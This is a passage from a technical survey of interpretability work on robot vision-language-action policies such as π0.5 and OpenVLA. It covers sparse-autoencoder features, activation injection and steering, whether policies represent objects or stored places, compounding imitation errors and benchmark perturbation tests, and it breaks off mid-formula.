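In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity is a better guide to its importance than the amount. In the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces the movements, removing any highly ranked feature makes the policy fail almost completely, so the policy depends on these features, but this is little evidence of what each one means. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing features chosen at events for one task harmed performance almost as much in other tasks, so these features are probably not tied to single demonstrations.

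The PaliGemma row is the hardest to reconcile with a simple reading of Swann's steering tests, which used the same layer. Adding a feature there changed what the arm did, but removing one had little effect. The two teams trained separate SAEs, so these aren't the same features. Still, pushing along a direction can change behaviour even if the policy doesn't need that direction, because other features carry the same information.

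*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows this kind of redundancy in a small language model. Suppressing any one of three features left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, while suppressing all three filled them with placeholder words, so a test that removes features one at a time would have missed their role. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with all three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random edits that distorted the activations by about the same amount, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the damage.

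Partial edits are more informative than switching features off. Jin and colleagues multiplied features in the action expert by 1.5 and measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. Amplifying one feature raised the average lift by 6.1 cm, and amplifying another, in a different task, raised it by 7.2 cm. All 50 runs succeeded. The first feature had been selected at random, not through the event ranking.

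They also steered a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips on command. Suppressing features in the action expert's last layer moved the hand further from the chips named in the instruction, but they could not reliably make the arm choose the other colour. They kept the edits small because stronger ones could cause large, dangerous movements.

### Features with more than one dimension

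An SAE feature is a single direction with a single score, which suits quantities that are either absent or present to some degree better than it suits positions and angles. Suppose two units represent the angle θ of the cup around the robot's base as (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE with eight evenly spaced directions and k = 1 reconstructs this with an average error of 5 per cent of the squared length. Each feature is active only when the cup is in one 45-degree sector. If the cup stays in one sector for most of a demonstration, that sector's feature is active for that time, and it is inactive in demonstrations with the cup elsewhere. Swann's classifier would label all eight features memorised, although the policy represents the angle as a continuous variable.

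*Block-sparse featurizers*, the subject of *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), give each feature a block of several numbers:

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g,

where z_g is a list of b numbers and D_g contains b directions. The k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖ survive. With b = 1 this is an SAE. In the cup example, one block with b = 2 reconstructs every angle exactly; its length shows that the feature is present, and the two numbers together give the angle. The researchers trained both kinds of network on about 52 million activations from the VLA MolmoAct2, without averaging over image patches and words. They found blocks that followed the position of the robot's hand, while the SAE's features each covered a separate part of the same range. At least some features that look like stored cases could therefore be pieces of a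 continuous variable.

The researchers compared how well the two methods steer the policy in scenes with an object at each end of a table. The instruction named one object, and the edit had to redirect the first predicted movement towards the other. They selected features on some scenes and tested them on new ones. "Recovery" is the edit's effect as a share of the effect of replacing the relevant activations outright.

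| What the edit changes | Blocks needed | Recovery | SAE features needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Position of the target | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Steering took fewer blocks than SAE features, but each block contains three numbers, so 20.40 blocks amount to about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE. The SAE also recovered more of the effect for the camera image. On this test, blocks are easier to interpret but not clearly better for steering. The table also shows that a policy spreads its information unevenly. A single feature late in the network can move the target's position, while changing which object the policy sees takes dozens of features.

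The same researchers traced one block, which fires when the robot recovers from a failure, to the training data. Masking less than 1.4 per cent of the training tokens from DROID removed the recovery behaviour, which suggests that the policy had learned it from a small part of its demonstrations.

### What a label leaves out

Swann and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that a feature isn't guaranteed to correspond to one human concept. They trained seven SAEs from different random starts on the same activations, and the strongest features in an example episode reappeared with similar timing. Other choices affect the results more than the random start does. When they kept words and images separate instead of averaging them, they found fewer than ten general features per layer, and many of these responded most to words such as "the" and "and". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier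 work showing that SAEs of different sizes don't converge on one basic set of features. The number of general features found therefore depends on the SAE as well as the policy.

A label can also correctly describe when a feature fires but be wrong about what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a language-model feature that is most active when the model explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity. They disappeared when the feature was turned up far enough, and at a moderate setting the model sometimes adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Testing at only one strength would not have shown this change. Swann's hovering-arm result is better supported because the effect matched the label, but one successful setting doesn't establish what the feature does at others.

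Broad coverage doesn't show what a feature tracks, either. In LIBERO, an object usually appears where it appeared in training. Grant and colleagues point out that object and place therefore vary together in every learned feature, and that steering one feature cannot separate them. The carrying feature in Swann's tests fires in more than 99 per cent of episodes and sends the arm to the basket, but the arm would move the same way if the feature represented the place where the basket has always been. Telling the two apart would require moving the basket before turning the feature up.

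## Copying activations between tasks to separate objects from places

Moving an object is the direct way to test whether a policy represents the object or the place where it usually sits. Activation injection is a less direct test. The researcher replaces the policy's activations in one episode with those recorded in another, then checks which task the robot's path resembles.

Grant, Zhao and Wang used both methods in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and concluded that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to points in the workspace rather than to objects. Many of their injection results would have been the same for a policy that tracks objects perfectly, so they are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. Tests that move an object without injecting activations are more informative.

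### How injection works

1. Run a source task with its own instruction. Each time the network runs, save the activations of the chosen layers.
2. Set up a different task, the destination task, and give the robot that task's instruction.
3. Each time the network runs, replace the live activations of layer ℓ at step t with the saved ones, h(ℓ, t) ← h_source(ℓ, t). The later layers continue from the copy.
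4. Compare the robot's actions with those from ordinary runs of both tasks.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two actions in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. If a stands for the actions of the injected run,

Δ = cos(a, a_source) − cos(a, a_destination).

A run follows the source if Δ is above 0.05 and the destination if Δ is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie. The override rate leaves out the ties:

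override = N(Δ > 0.05) / [N(Δ > 0.05) + N(Δ < −0.05)].

If 60 of 100 runs follow the source, 10 follow the destination and 30 are ties, the override rate is 60/70, or 86 per cent.

The main experiment replaced layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, the last two of its 18 layers (counting from 0).

### Override rates and how they depend on the measure

Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens.

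| Policy | Runs | Destination task completed | Override, ties left out | Source closer, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

The last column counts every run with Δ above zero. For X-VLA and GR00T, it also covers fewer runs and compares the velocity of the robot's hand rather than the network's output actions. Only 5.6 per cent of GR00T's runs were ties on that measure, so the drop from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent must come mostly from the change of measure or of runs, not from leaving out ties.

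The two rates reported for X-VLA, 99.8 and 52.8 per cent, must come from different measurements. By hand velocity, 32.7 per cent of its runs were ties. If 99.8 per cent of the remaining runs had followed the source, at least 67 per cent of all runs would have been closer to the source, but the reported figure is 52.8 per cent. With the network's actions as the measure and ties included, X-VLA's rate is 39.5 per cent.

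Grant and colleagues also tested how often disruption alone would make a policy's actions closer to the source, by injecting random directions of the same size into the same layers of π0.5. This happened in 50 per cent of 50 runs, and in 45.5 per cent of 200 runs in a repeat. If other policies behave similarly when disrupted, the averages for SmolVLA and GR00T are close to chance.

The rates varied widely within those averages. SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent combines 78.6 per cent for injection into its action expert with 25.6 per cent for injection into its vision-language part. GR00T's rate was 85.6 per cent on LIBERO's Goal suite, a set of ten tasks that share one scene, but 52.2 per cent on the Object suite and 33.3 per cent on long tasks.

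Cosine similarity compares directions step by step, so a run can score as similar to the source even if its path drifts away from the source path. For π0.5, Grant and colleagues also compared whole paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two paths before measuring the distance between them. The injected path was closer to the source path in 87.0 per cent of 338 runs. On the long tasks it was closer in only 45.8 per cent of 24 runs, which Grant and colleagues attribute to injected runs ending early.

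### The tests on a real arm

For the physical tests, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e robot arm. They then copied activations in both directions between two of the tasks: putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm performed the source task.

| Condition | Source: stacking; instruction: plush toy | Source: plush toy; instruction: stacking |
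|---|---|---|
| Source activations injected | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction injected | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Even in the eight failures with the plush toy, the arm first reached for the toy and went off course only after failing to grasp it.

The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs with injected activations, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. But when given the source task's instruction without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position.

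### What replacing the last two layers guarantees

Only the uninjected runs show what the policy does with a moved object. *FailPatch* (2026) reports that π0.5's action expert keeps a separate list of 1,024 activations for each of the 50 actions in a chunk, and that a fixed final step turns these lists into actions. In the injected runs, overwriting layer 17 overwrites the lists, so the live images and the instruction can no longer affect the output.

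π0.5 is a flow policy, so it starts each chunk from random noise ε and adds K small velocity steps:

a = ε + (1/K) Σₖ vₖ.

The network computes each velocity vₖ from its last-layer activations. With those activations copied, every velocity is the source's, and the sum equals a_source − ε_source. The injected chunk is therefore

a = a_source + (ε_destination − ε_source).

If both runs start from the same noise, the output is exactly the source run's action chunk. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, and on the real arm they reused the source's noise. The arm was in effect replaying recorded commands, so it had to go to the recorded position.

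The same would happen with a policy that follows the rule "reach to where the cup is". If we record its last layer with the cup at 2 cm, then move the cup to 5 cm and inject the recording, the hand goes to 2 cm, although the policy tracks cups perfectly. The 50 out of 50 result therefore doesn't show whether π0.5 represents objects or places. When the injected sequence ended, the arm went through fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions. This is one hint of a tie to places, but by then the arm was in a situation that no demonstration contained.

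Several of the control experiments also can't rule out replayed commands. Random injections show only that disturbing the policy isn't enough to produce the source task. Cutting the fine-tuning data from 1,693 demonstrations to 168 left the override rate at 54 out of 54 runs, which replay would also produce. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the saved steps, between 70 and 87 per cent of runs still followed the source. Replayed commands could have this effect even out of order, because π0.5's actions in LIBERO are changes in the hand's position, which add up to the same total in any order.

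They also blended the activations in both layers, taking a share α from the source and 1 − α from the live run. With α = 0.25, 4 of 35 runs followed the source, and with α = 0.5, 34 of 35 did. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives, blending in both layers leaves a live share of (1 − α)², which is 56 per cent for α = 0.25 and 25 per cent for α = 0.5. The runs therefore switch to following the source at roughly the α we would expect from mixing two motor commands.

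The choice of tasks also makes it hard to tell whether the robot is going to an object or to a place. In 1,614 of the 1,968 simulated π0.5 runs, both tasks came from the Goal suite, where the source task's objects are present and in their usual places, so a robot that performs the source task reaches the object and the place at the same time.

Injecting into an earlier layer of OpenVLA-OFT does not avoid the replay problem if the copy covers the whole layer. This policy sends images, instruction and actions through a single stack of layers, so the later layers then receive nothing from the live scene. The effect is much like showing the network the source task's camera images. Grant and colleagues injected at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 31 of 32, separately and all together, and the override rate was at least 90.8 per cent in every suite. A useful early edit would change the goal and leave the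 live image in place.

### What happens when the instruction is wrong or missing

Changing the instruction is a simple way to alter the goal while the policy still sees the scene. Grant and colleagues gave the policies empty instructions and instructions that named the wrong object. The table shows how often each policy completed the original task.

| Policy and suite | Correct instruction | Empty | Wrong object |
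|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | – |
| π0.5, Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100% | 96.0% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% | – |
| X-VLA, Object | 100% | 60.0% | 60–90% |
| X-VLA, Goal | 94.0% | 10.0% | 4–10% |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 93.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, Object | 89.2% | 0% | – |

In the Object suite, the scene often shows which task to perform, so most of the policies sometimes succeed without the instruction. In the Goal suite, the scene fits all ten tasks, so a policy that always performed the same one would score 10 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA scored close to that without an instruction. The version of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO never succeeded without an instruction, even in the Object suite. A version trained on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, scored 82 per cent on easy tasks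 without an instruction and 85 per cent with one.

π0.5 also doesn't seem to follow the meaning of a sentence closely. When the instruction told it not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 86.7 per cent under the normal instruction.

Yet a linear probe on the late layers of each policy identified the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that the policies encode the instruction but use it only when the scene does not determine the goal. The prompt results support the claim about when policies use the instruction, except in SmolVLA's LIBERO version. The probe is weaker evidence that the policies encode it, because an empty instruction is shorter than a full sentence and a negated one contains extra words. A network could separate these types without representing which object the sentence names. When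 Grant and colleagues classified the goal instead, accuracy on π0.5's vision-language part peaked at 76.4 per cent.

*STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test of whether the target information that a probe can read from OpenVLA's activations affects the model's actions. For 100 pairs of instructions naming different targets, the researchers copied layer-16 activations from a run with the first instruction into a run with the second. This did little to redirect the movement. The action moved closer to the one for the first instruction in only 37 per cent of cases, and the average distance between the two rose slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34.

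### Which words change the action

An instruction can alter a robot's movement without determining whether the task succeeds. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured this effect on movement in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("right" for "left"), naming objects absent from the scene, and replacing the instruction with an empty string.

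They then ran the network with the changed instruction, but restored one layer of the action expert to its activations under the correct instruction. The effect of layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = loss with layer ℓ restored − loss with the changed instruction,

where the loss is the flow policy's error on the demonstrated action. A negative effect means that the restored layer brings the output closer to the demonstration.

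Copying activations requires a separate run for every layer, so the study also used an approximation that needs less compute, based on the gradient of the loss. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.95, but hardly at all for π0.5, with a correlation of 0.09. For reversed directions in π0.5, restoring some layers clearly lowered the loss, but the approximation estimated almost no effect. Conclusions about π0.5's layers should therefore be based on the exact method.

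Both policies' outputs changed a lot when the instruction was empty or its direction was reversed, but much less when it named an absent object. An instruction may mainly select a place to go, since "left" and "right" indicate different places and an unfamiliar noun indicates none. Or the policies may have learned to use directions well but didn't use nouns because the scene made them redundant. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the original demonstration and didn't run the robot. A large change shows that a word influenced the action, but not that the policy used the word correctly.

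### Supplying a goal through the language pathway

Grant and colleagues ran the robot after editing its language pathway. They replaced the instruction with filler text of the same length, so the policy had no goal, and recorded how the activations at the instruction's positions differed from those under the true instruction. Adding this difference at a single layer was often enough for the policy to perform the chosen task while still receiving live camera images. For π0.5, they averaged the difference over all positions and added the average as one direction. The table shows how many runs completed the chosen task.

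| Policy | Filler only | True instruction | Filler, difference added position by position | Filler, one averaged direction added | Filler, random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 139 of 150 | – | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 86 of 90 | 50 of 90 | – | 3 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 93 of 100 | – | 10 of 100 |
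| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 | – | 6 of 30 |

In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of PaliGemma, but a pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed, so the action expert apparently gets its goal from early layers of the vision-language part. The successful edit is much better evidence of control than the late injections, because the policy still had to compute the movement from its visual input. A difference taken from another task almost never produced the chosen task.

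Grant and colleagues credit the visual pathway with selecting the movement, partly because copying all of PaliGemma's activations into runs with an empty instruction recovered between 62 and 88 per cent of the lost success. But those activations came from runs with the correct instruction, so they contained the goal as well as the image, which weakens the claim. When only the activations at the instruction's positions were replaced, π0.5 succeeded in 137 of 150 runs, which suggests that those positions carried most of the missing information.

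The edits don't separate objects from places, because every object was in the same position as in training. The single direction that makes π0.5 fetch the wine bottle could represent either the bottle or its position at the back left.

### Why averaging over tokens can break a policy

SmolVLA's response to the goal edits shows that a goal can be spread across positions so that averaging over them loses it. The same issue affects SAEs, which some researchers train on each token's activations separately and others train on activations averaged over tokens. Grant and colleagues trained both kinds, replaced the policies' activations with the SAE reconstructions, and ran the robots.

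| Policy | No SAE | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action part | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

π0.5's action expert has one token for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. If all 50 receive the same reconstruction, the network loses the differences between an early reach and a later grasp. X-VLA tolerates this, presumably because its action tokens have more similar activations.

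But the instruction signal in X-VLA is lost when activations are averaged. Adding the goal difference still produced 54 successes in 90 runs after a per-token SAE reconstructed the policy's language activations. When Grant and colleagues averaged both the activations and the difference, only 2 runs succeeded. The better way to train an SAE therefore depends on which signal a researcher wants to keep, even within one policy.

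Much of the drop in success comes from replacing the activations. When Grant and colleagues added only the SAE's edit to the original activations, success with averaged SAEs rose from 0 to 73.3 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 2.0 to 82.0 per cent for GR00T, each in a single test setting. Swann and colleagues averaged over tokens to find their features but steered by addition, so the drop in this table isn't evidence against their hovering-arm result.

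### Joining the halves of two tasks

If a policy stores whole demonstrations, an edit that switches from one goal to another halfway through should produce little useful behaviour. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested this on π0. For each task, Li computed a "text latent", 𝒯, by averaging the activations at the instruction's token positions, in every hidden layer, over all steps of 20 demonstrations. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded in 16 to 28 per cent of runs, depending on the task suite. Adding 𝒯 raised this to between 81 and 94 per cent.

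Li then combined two tasks. For instance, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but not to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. At step i, the edit to the activations h simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α)(𝒯₁ − 𝒯₂), with α = i/λ,

where λ is roughly the length of a task. The edit starts by favouring the first task and suppressing the second, has no effect halfway through, and ends by favouring the second.

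The activation edit raised π0's success rate on 20 such combined tasks from 9 to 83 per cent. π0 could combine the reach from one task with the placement from another, along a path that nobody had demonstrated, so it stores something smaller than a whole demonstration. Most of the gain doesn't require the edit, since switching from the first task's instruction to the second's halfway through raised success to 69 per cent.

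In four of the 20 tasks, Li also separated an object from its place. In one, orange juice was where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle was elsewhere within reach. Given the instruction and text latent for the wine bottle, π0 went to the bottle's old place and picked up the orange juice. Such edits succeeded in 85 per cent of runs across the four tasks.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that π0 represents "wine bottle" as a place, because the text latent has the same weakness as other copied activations. The instruction's words stay the same throughout an episode, but their activations change from step to step because they take in information from the images. A latent averaged over demonstrations may therefore contain the bottle's old position, which the edit would add to the new scene.

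### Moving the object and leaving the activations alone

Li also ran tests without any edits, using LIBERO's Object suite, where the target is at the centre of the scene in five tasks and at the top right in the other five. Li gave the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" in the first five tasks and "pick up the alphabet soup" in the others, even though those items were often elsewhere in the scene. Four VLAs still picked up the object at the target's usual position in 86 to 99 per cent of runs. When Li moved the targets, all four scored zero. The arm went to the old position, picked up whatever was there and put it in the basket.

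These results rule out a policy that reliably finds the named object. The instruction could instead select a stored location, or the policy could recognise the scene and repeat the movement it learned for that scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates these explanations by changing which object the instruction requests. A policy that relies on the scene would still move to the original task's location, while one that relies on the instruction would move to where the new object was during training. The π family of policies moved to the new object's training location, so they use an object's name to select a stored location.

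This agrees with Li but conflicts with an analysis by Grant and colleagues, who changed the object's name in π0.5's instruction and found no significant difference in the hand's final position in any of three suites. This is weak evidence that the name has no effect, especially since one suite had only 60 runs, but neither result explains the other.

Another fine-tuned policy clearly relied on the scene. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the robot had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the name, it reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. When they kept the name but swapped the positions of the fruit and another object, it grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 runs and went to the old position in the other 15.

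Policies differ in how strongly they tie objects to places. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* compared six VLAs after swapping the objects' positions. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's training place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. On the UR10e, a differently fine-tuned π0.5 reached for an object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The demonstrations for that policy may have trained it to rely more on vision, because people who set up a table by hand rarely put things in exactly the same spot.

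It is also unclear whether these policies store a place relative to the robot's base or relative to the table, since the two are indistinguishable as long as the table stays still. Grant and colleagues suggest shifting the whole simulated scene to separate them, but they did not try it. If the arm still went to the same point relative to its base, the policy would not be using the scene's layout to aim. If the arm's target moved with the table, the policy would be using the scene to locate the place, even if it did not locate the object itself.

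## Predicting what a policy does in a new situation

A policy that moves the robot's hand to a stored position will miss a moved object by the distance the object moved. This prediction follows from a claim about what the policy stores, and it specifies the size of the miss, so a test could prove it wrong. The other accounts of what a policy stores lead to similar predictions.

### How wrong each kind of storage can be

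Let a*(s) be the right action in situation s, and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. For any stored case sᵢ,

‖a*(s) − a*(sᵢ)‖ ≤ L·d(s, sᵢ).

A policy that replays the nearest demonstration outputs a*(sᵢ), so its error is at most L times the distance to that demonstration. For the cups at 0, 2 and 10 cm, L is 1, because the correct hand position moves as far as the cup does. The earlier misses of 3 cm for the cup at 5 cm and 5 cm for the cup at 15 cm therefore equal the distances to the nearest demonstration.

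A prototype's action is the mean of its members' actions, so its error is at most L times the average distance from the new situation to the members. If a policy estimates the cup's position and acts correctly on the estimate, its error is at most L times the error in the estimate, however far the cup is from its positions in the demonstrations. A policy that follows a rule can fail even very close to a demonstration if the rule uses the wrong feature, but if the rule uses the right features, the policy's error does not grow with distance.

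The nearest-demonstration limit is only useful if the right action changes gradually between situations. If the robot in the post example should pass on whichever side it is already on, the right action is −15 cm for a start 1 mm left of the centre line and +15 cm for a start 1 mm to the right. The action from a demonstration that started only 2 mm away can therefore be wrong by 30 cm.

The distance must also be measured in terms that matter for the action. A policy that compares raw pixels can pick a demonstration in which the cup was 20 cm from its current position. The limit is then 20 cm, even if a closer demonstration was available.

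### The cost of covering a workspace

Suppose an object can be anywhere in a 1 m square, and an engineer records 100 demonstrations, one in the middle of each 10 cm cell. The worst place for a new object is the corner of a cell, 7.1 cm from the nearest demonstration, which is too far off for most grasps. To keep the error below 2 cm, the engineer has to reduce the spacing to 2.8 cm, which takes about 1,250 demonstrations.

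When two objects move independently, a policy that stores whole scenes needs a demonstration for every pair of positions. At 10 cm spacing, each object has 100 positions, so the policy needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 demonstrations. A policy that represents each object separately needs only 100 for each object, or about 200 in total. With three objects, the first policy needs 1,000,000 demonstrations and the second needs about 300.

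If both objects change position between demonstrations, 100 demonstrations could be enough for the separate representation. But the engineer would have to pair each cup position with different plate positions. Otherwise, the policy could find the plate by looking at the cup. The number can also only be this low if the objects don't get in each other's way. If the plate sometimes blocks the path to the cup, the right movement depends on both positions together, and demonstrations that vary one object at a time don't show that movement.

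### How small errors build up

The calculations so far concern a single decision, but each action also affects the policy's later inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that errors compound as a result. They bound how much worse the policy can perform than the expert it imitates, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length.

A simple version of the argument assumes that a policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it is in situations that the expert visits. After its first mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step t therefore costs at most T − t + 1 steps out of T. Adding these up gives

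expected wrong steps ≤ Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2.

If a policy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 on a 200-step task, the limit is about 20 wrong steps. If the policy always recovers within ten steps, the limit is 0.001 × 10 × 200 = 2. These are upper limits and don't predict how badly any particular policy will do. To reduce the problem, Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms that train the policy over several episodes of interaction instead of on a fixed set of recordings.

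Looking at the scene often can also limit drift. Suppose every step adds 1 mm of error and carries over a share ρ of the existing error:

eₜ₊₁ = ρ·eₜ + 1 mm.

If the policy never corrects itself (ρ = 1), the hand is 100 mm off after 100 steps. If it uses each new observation to remove a fifth of the error (ρ = 0.8), the error levels off at 5 mm. If its reactions increase the existing error by 5% at each step (ρ = 1.05), the error reaches 2.6 metres after 100 steps.

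A policy takes no new observations while it carries out an action chunk. If it corrects its whole error at each observation, a chunk of 16 actions lets the error grow to 16 mm, compared with 1 mm for a policy that observes after every action. But observing only helps if the policy responds by moving back. If a policy stores its actions as displacements, replaying the nearest demonstration keeps the hand parallel to the recorded path, so ρ stays at 1 however often the policy observes. If it stores them as positions, the next command brings the hand back to the path. Neither way of storing actions helps when the cup has moved, because the recorded path then leads to the wrong place.

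### Far from every demonstration

When an image resembles nothing in training, the nearest demonstration may be so far away that the limit says almost nothing. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, then drift towards a single output. They call it the optimal constant solution, the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

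f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ are the training answers and ℓ is the loss. For squared error, f* is the mean answer. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is how often each label occurs.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation of the drift, a trained layer responds mainly to a few directions in its input, and the activations for unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, the constants that each layer adds, dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave nearly the optimal constant solution. For example, suppose the cup is at 10 cm and a reaching network outputs the mean of 4 cm plus a signal of 6 cm. If an unfamiliar image halves the signal in each of three layers, 0.75 cm is left and the hand goes to 4.75 cm.

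To test the idea, they trained networks on eight datasets of images or text, with three different losses. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the networks' outputs were to the constant. In networks that predict a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose with unfamiliarity, so the drift isn't just outputs shrinking towards zero. They also found exceptions, including images altered to mislead the network.

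The hypothesis doesn't cover inputs made up of only a few numbers. A ReLU network that receives only the cup's position, as a single number, computes a function made of straight pieces. Beyond the last bend, the function continues in a straight line, so its output may end up far from the mean.

Kang and colleagues left imitation learning for future work. Their idea also needs adapting for a diffusion policy, which receives a noisy action as well as an image. If the image's signal fades but the noisy action's doesn't, the best the network can do is denoise without the image. A perfect denoiser would then produce one of the training actions, with the random start determining which. For the three cups, an unrecognisable image would give a different result under each account.

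| What the policy does | Where the hand goes |
|---|---|
| Drifts to the mean (squared error) | 4 cm in every run |
| Denoises without the image (diffusion) | 0, 2 or 10 cm, each in a third of runs |
| Recalls one default demonstration | the same one of 0, 2 or 10 cm in every run |

The closest evidence comes from one policy on one task. When its images were badly altered, the cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues fell back on the same one or two of its 30 demonstrations. This counts against drift to the mean, which would have produced a movement nobody had demonstrated, and against denoising without the image, which should have spread the runs over many demonstrations.

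If outputs drift to a constant, engineers can try to make that constant safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) or for abstaining (0). The average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions drift to these averages abstains. As images became less familiar, these networks abstained more, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. A cloned policy resembles the ordinary classifier unless its demonstrators sometimes stopped when they were unsure.

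### What happens when one thing changes

Robot benchmarks usually test much smaller changes. In LIBERO's standard evaluation, each test task repeats a training task with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one part of each task at a time and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 runs per task. The table shows π0.5's success on five tasks from the Goal suite. "New task" means a different target or action, using only objects and actions from the training data.

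| Task | Original | Object's look | Object's position | Wording | New task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl in the top drawer | 98% | 98% | 94% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 98% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 100% | 98% | 88% | 96% | 2% | 12% |
| Bowl on the stove | 98% | 96% | 0% | 98% | 4% | 78% |
| Bowl on the plate | 90% | 90% | 0% | 92% | 2% | 4% |

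OpenVLA and π0 scored zero in this suite when objects had moved. π0.5 averaged 38 per cent over the suite's ten tasks, but on each task in the table it either nearly always succeeded or always failed, so the average poorly predicts its performance on any one of them.

A policy that goes to stored places should tolerate changes in appearance and wording but fail when objects move far enough. OpenVLA and π0 fit this pattern well. π0.5 fits it in some tasks, but going to a stored place doesn't explain 94 or 98 per cent success after an object moved, unless the object moved only slightly or didn't matter to the task. It also doesn't explain why new surroundings affected π0.5 so much when it had to put the bowl on the plate. A policy that uses the whole scene to select a movement could fail when the surroundings change.

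Such separate changes reveal whether a policy benefits from finding objects in new places or from generalising to new tasks, as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues. The paper argues that they also reveal whether it benefits from robustness to appearance or wording, but a policy that ignores both an object's look and its instruction would pass the appearance and wording tests too. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy told to fetch salad dressing made the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string, and also when a can of alphabet soup replaced the dressing.

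### How far an object has to move

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measured how much of LIBERO a stored position could solve. For each task they computed the placement radius

R = min_c max_s ‖x(s) − c‖,

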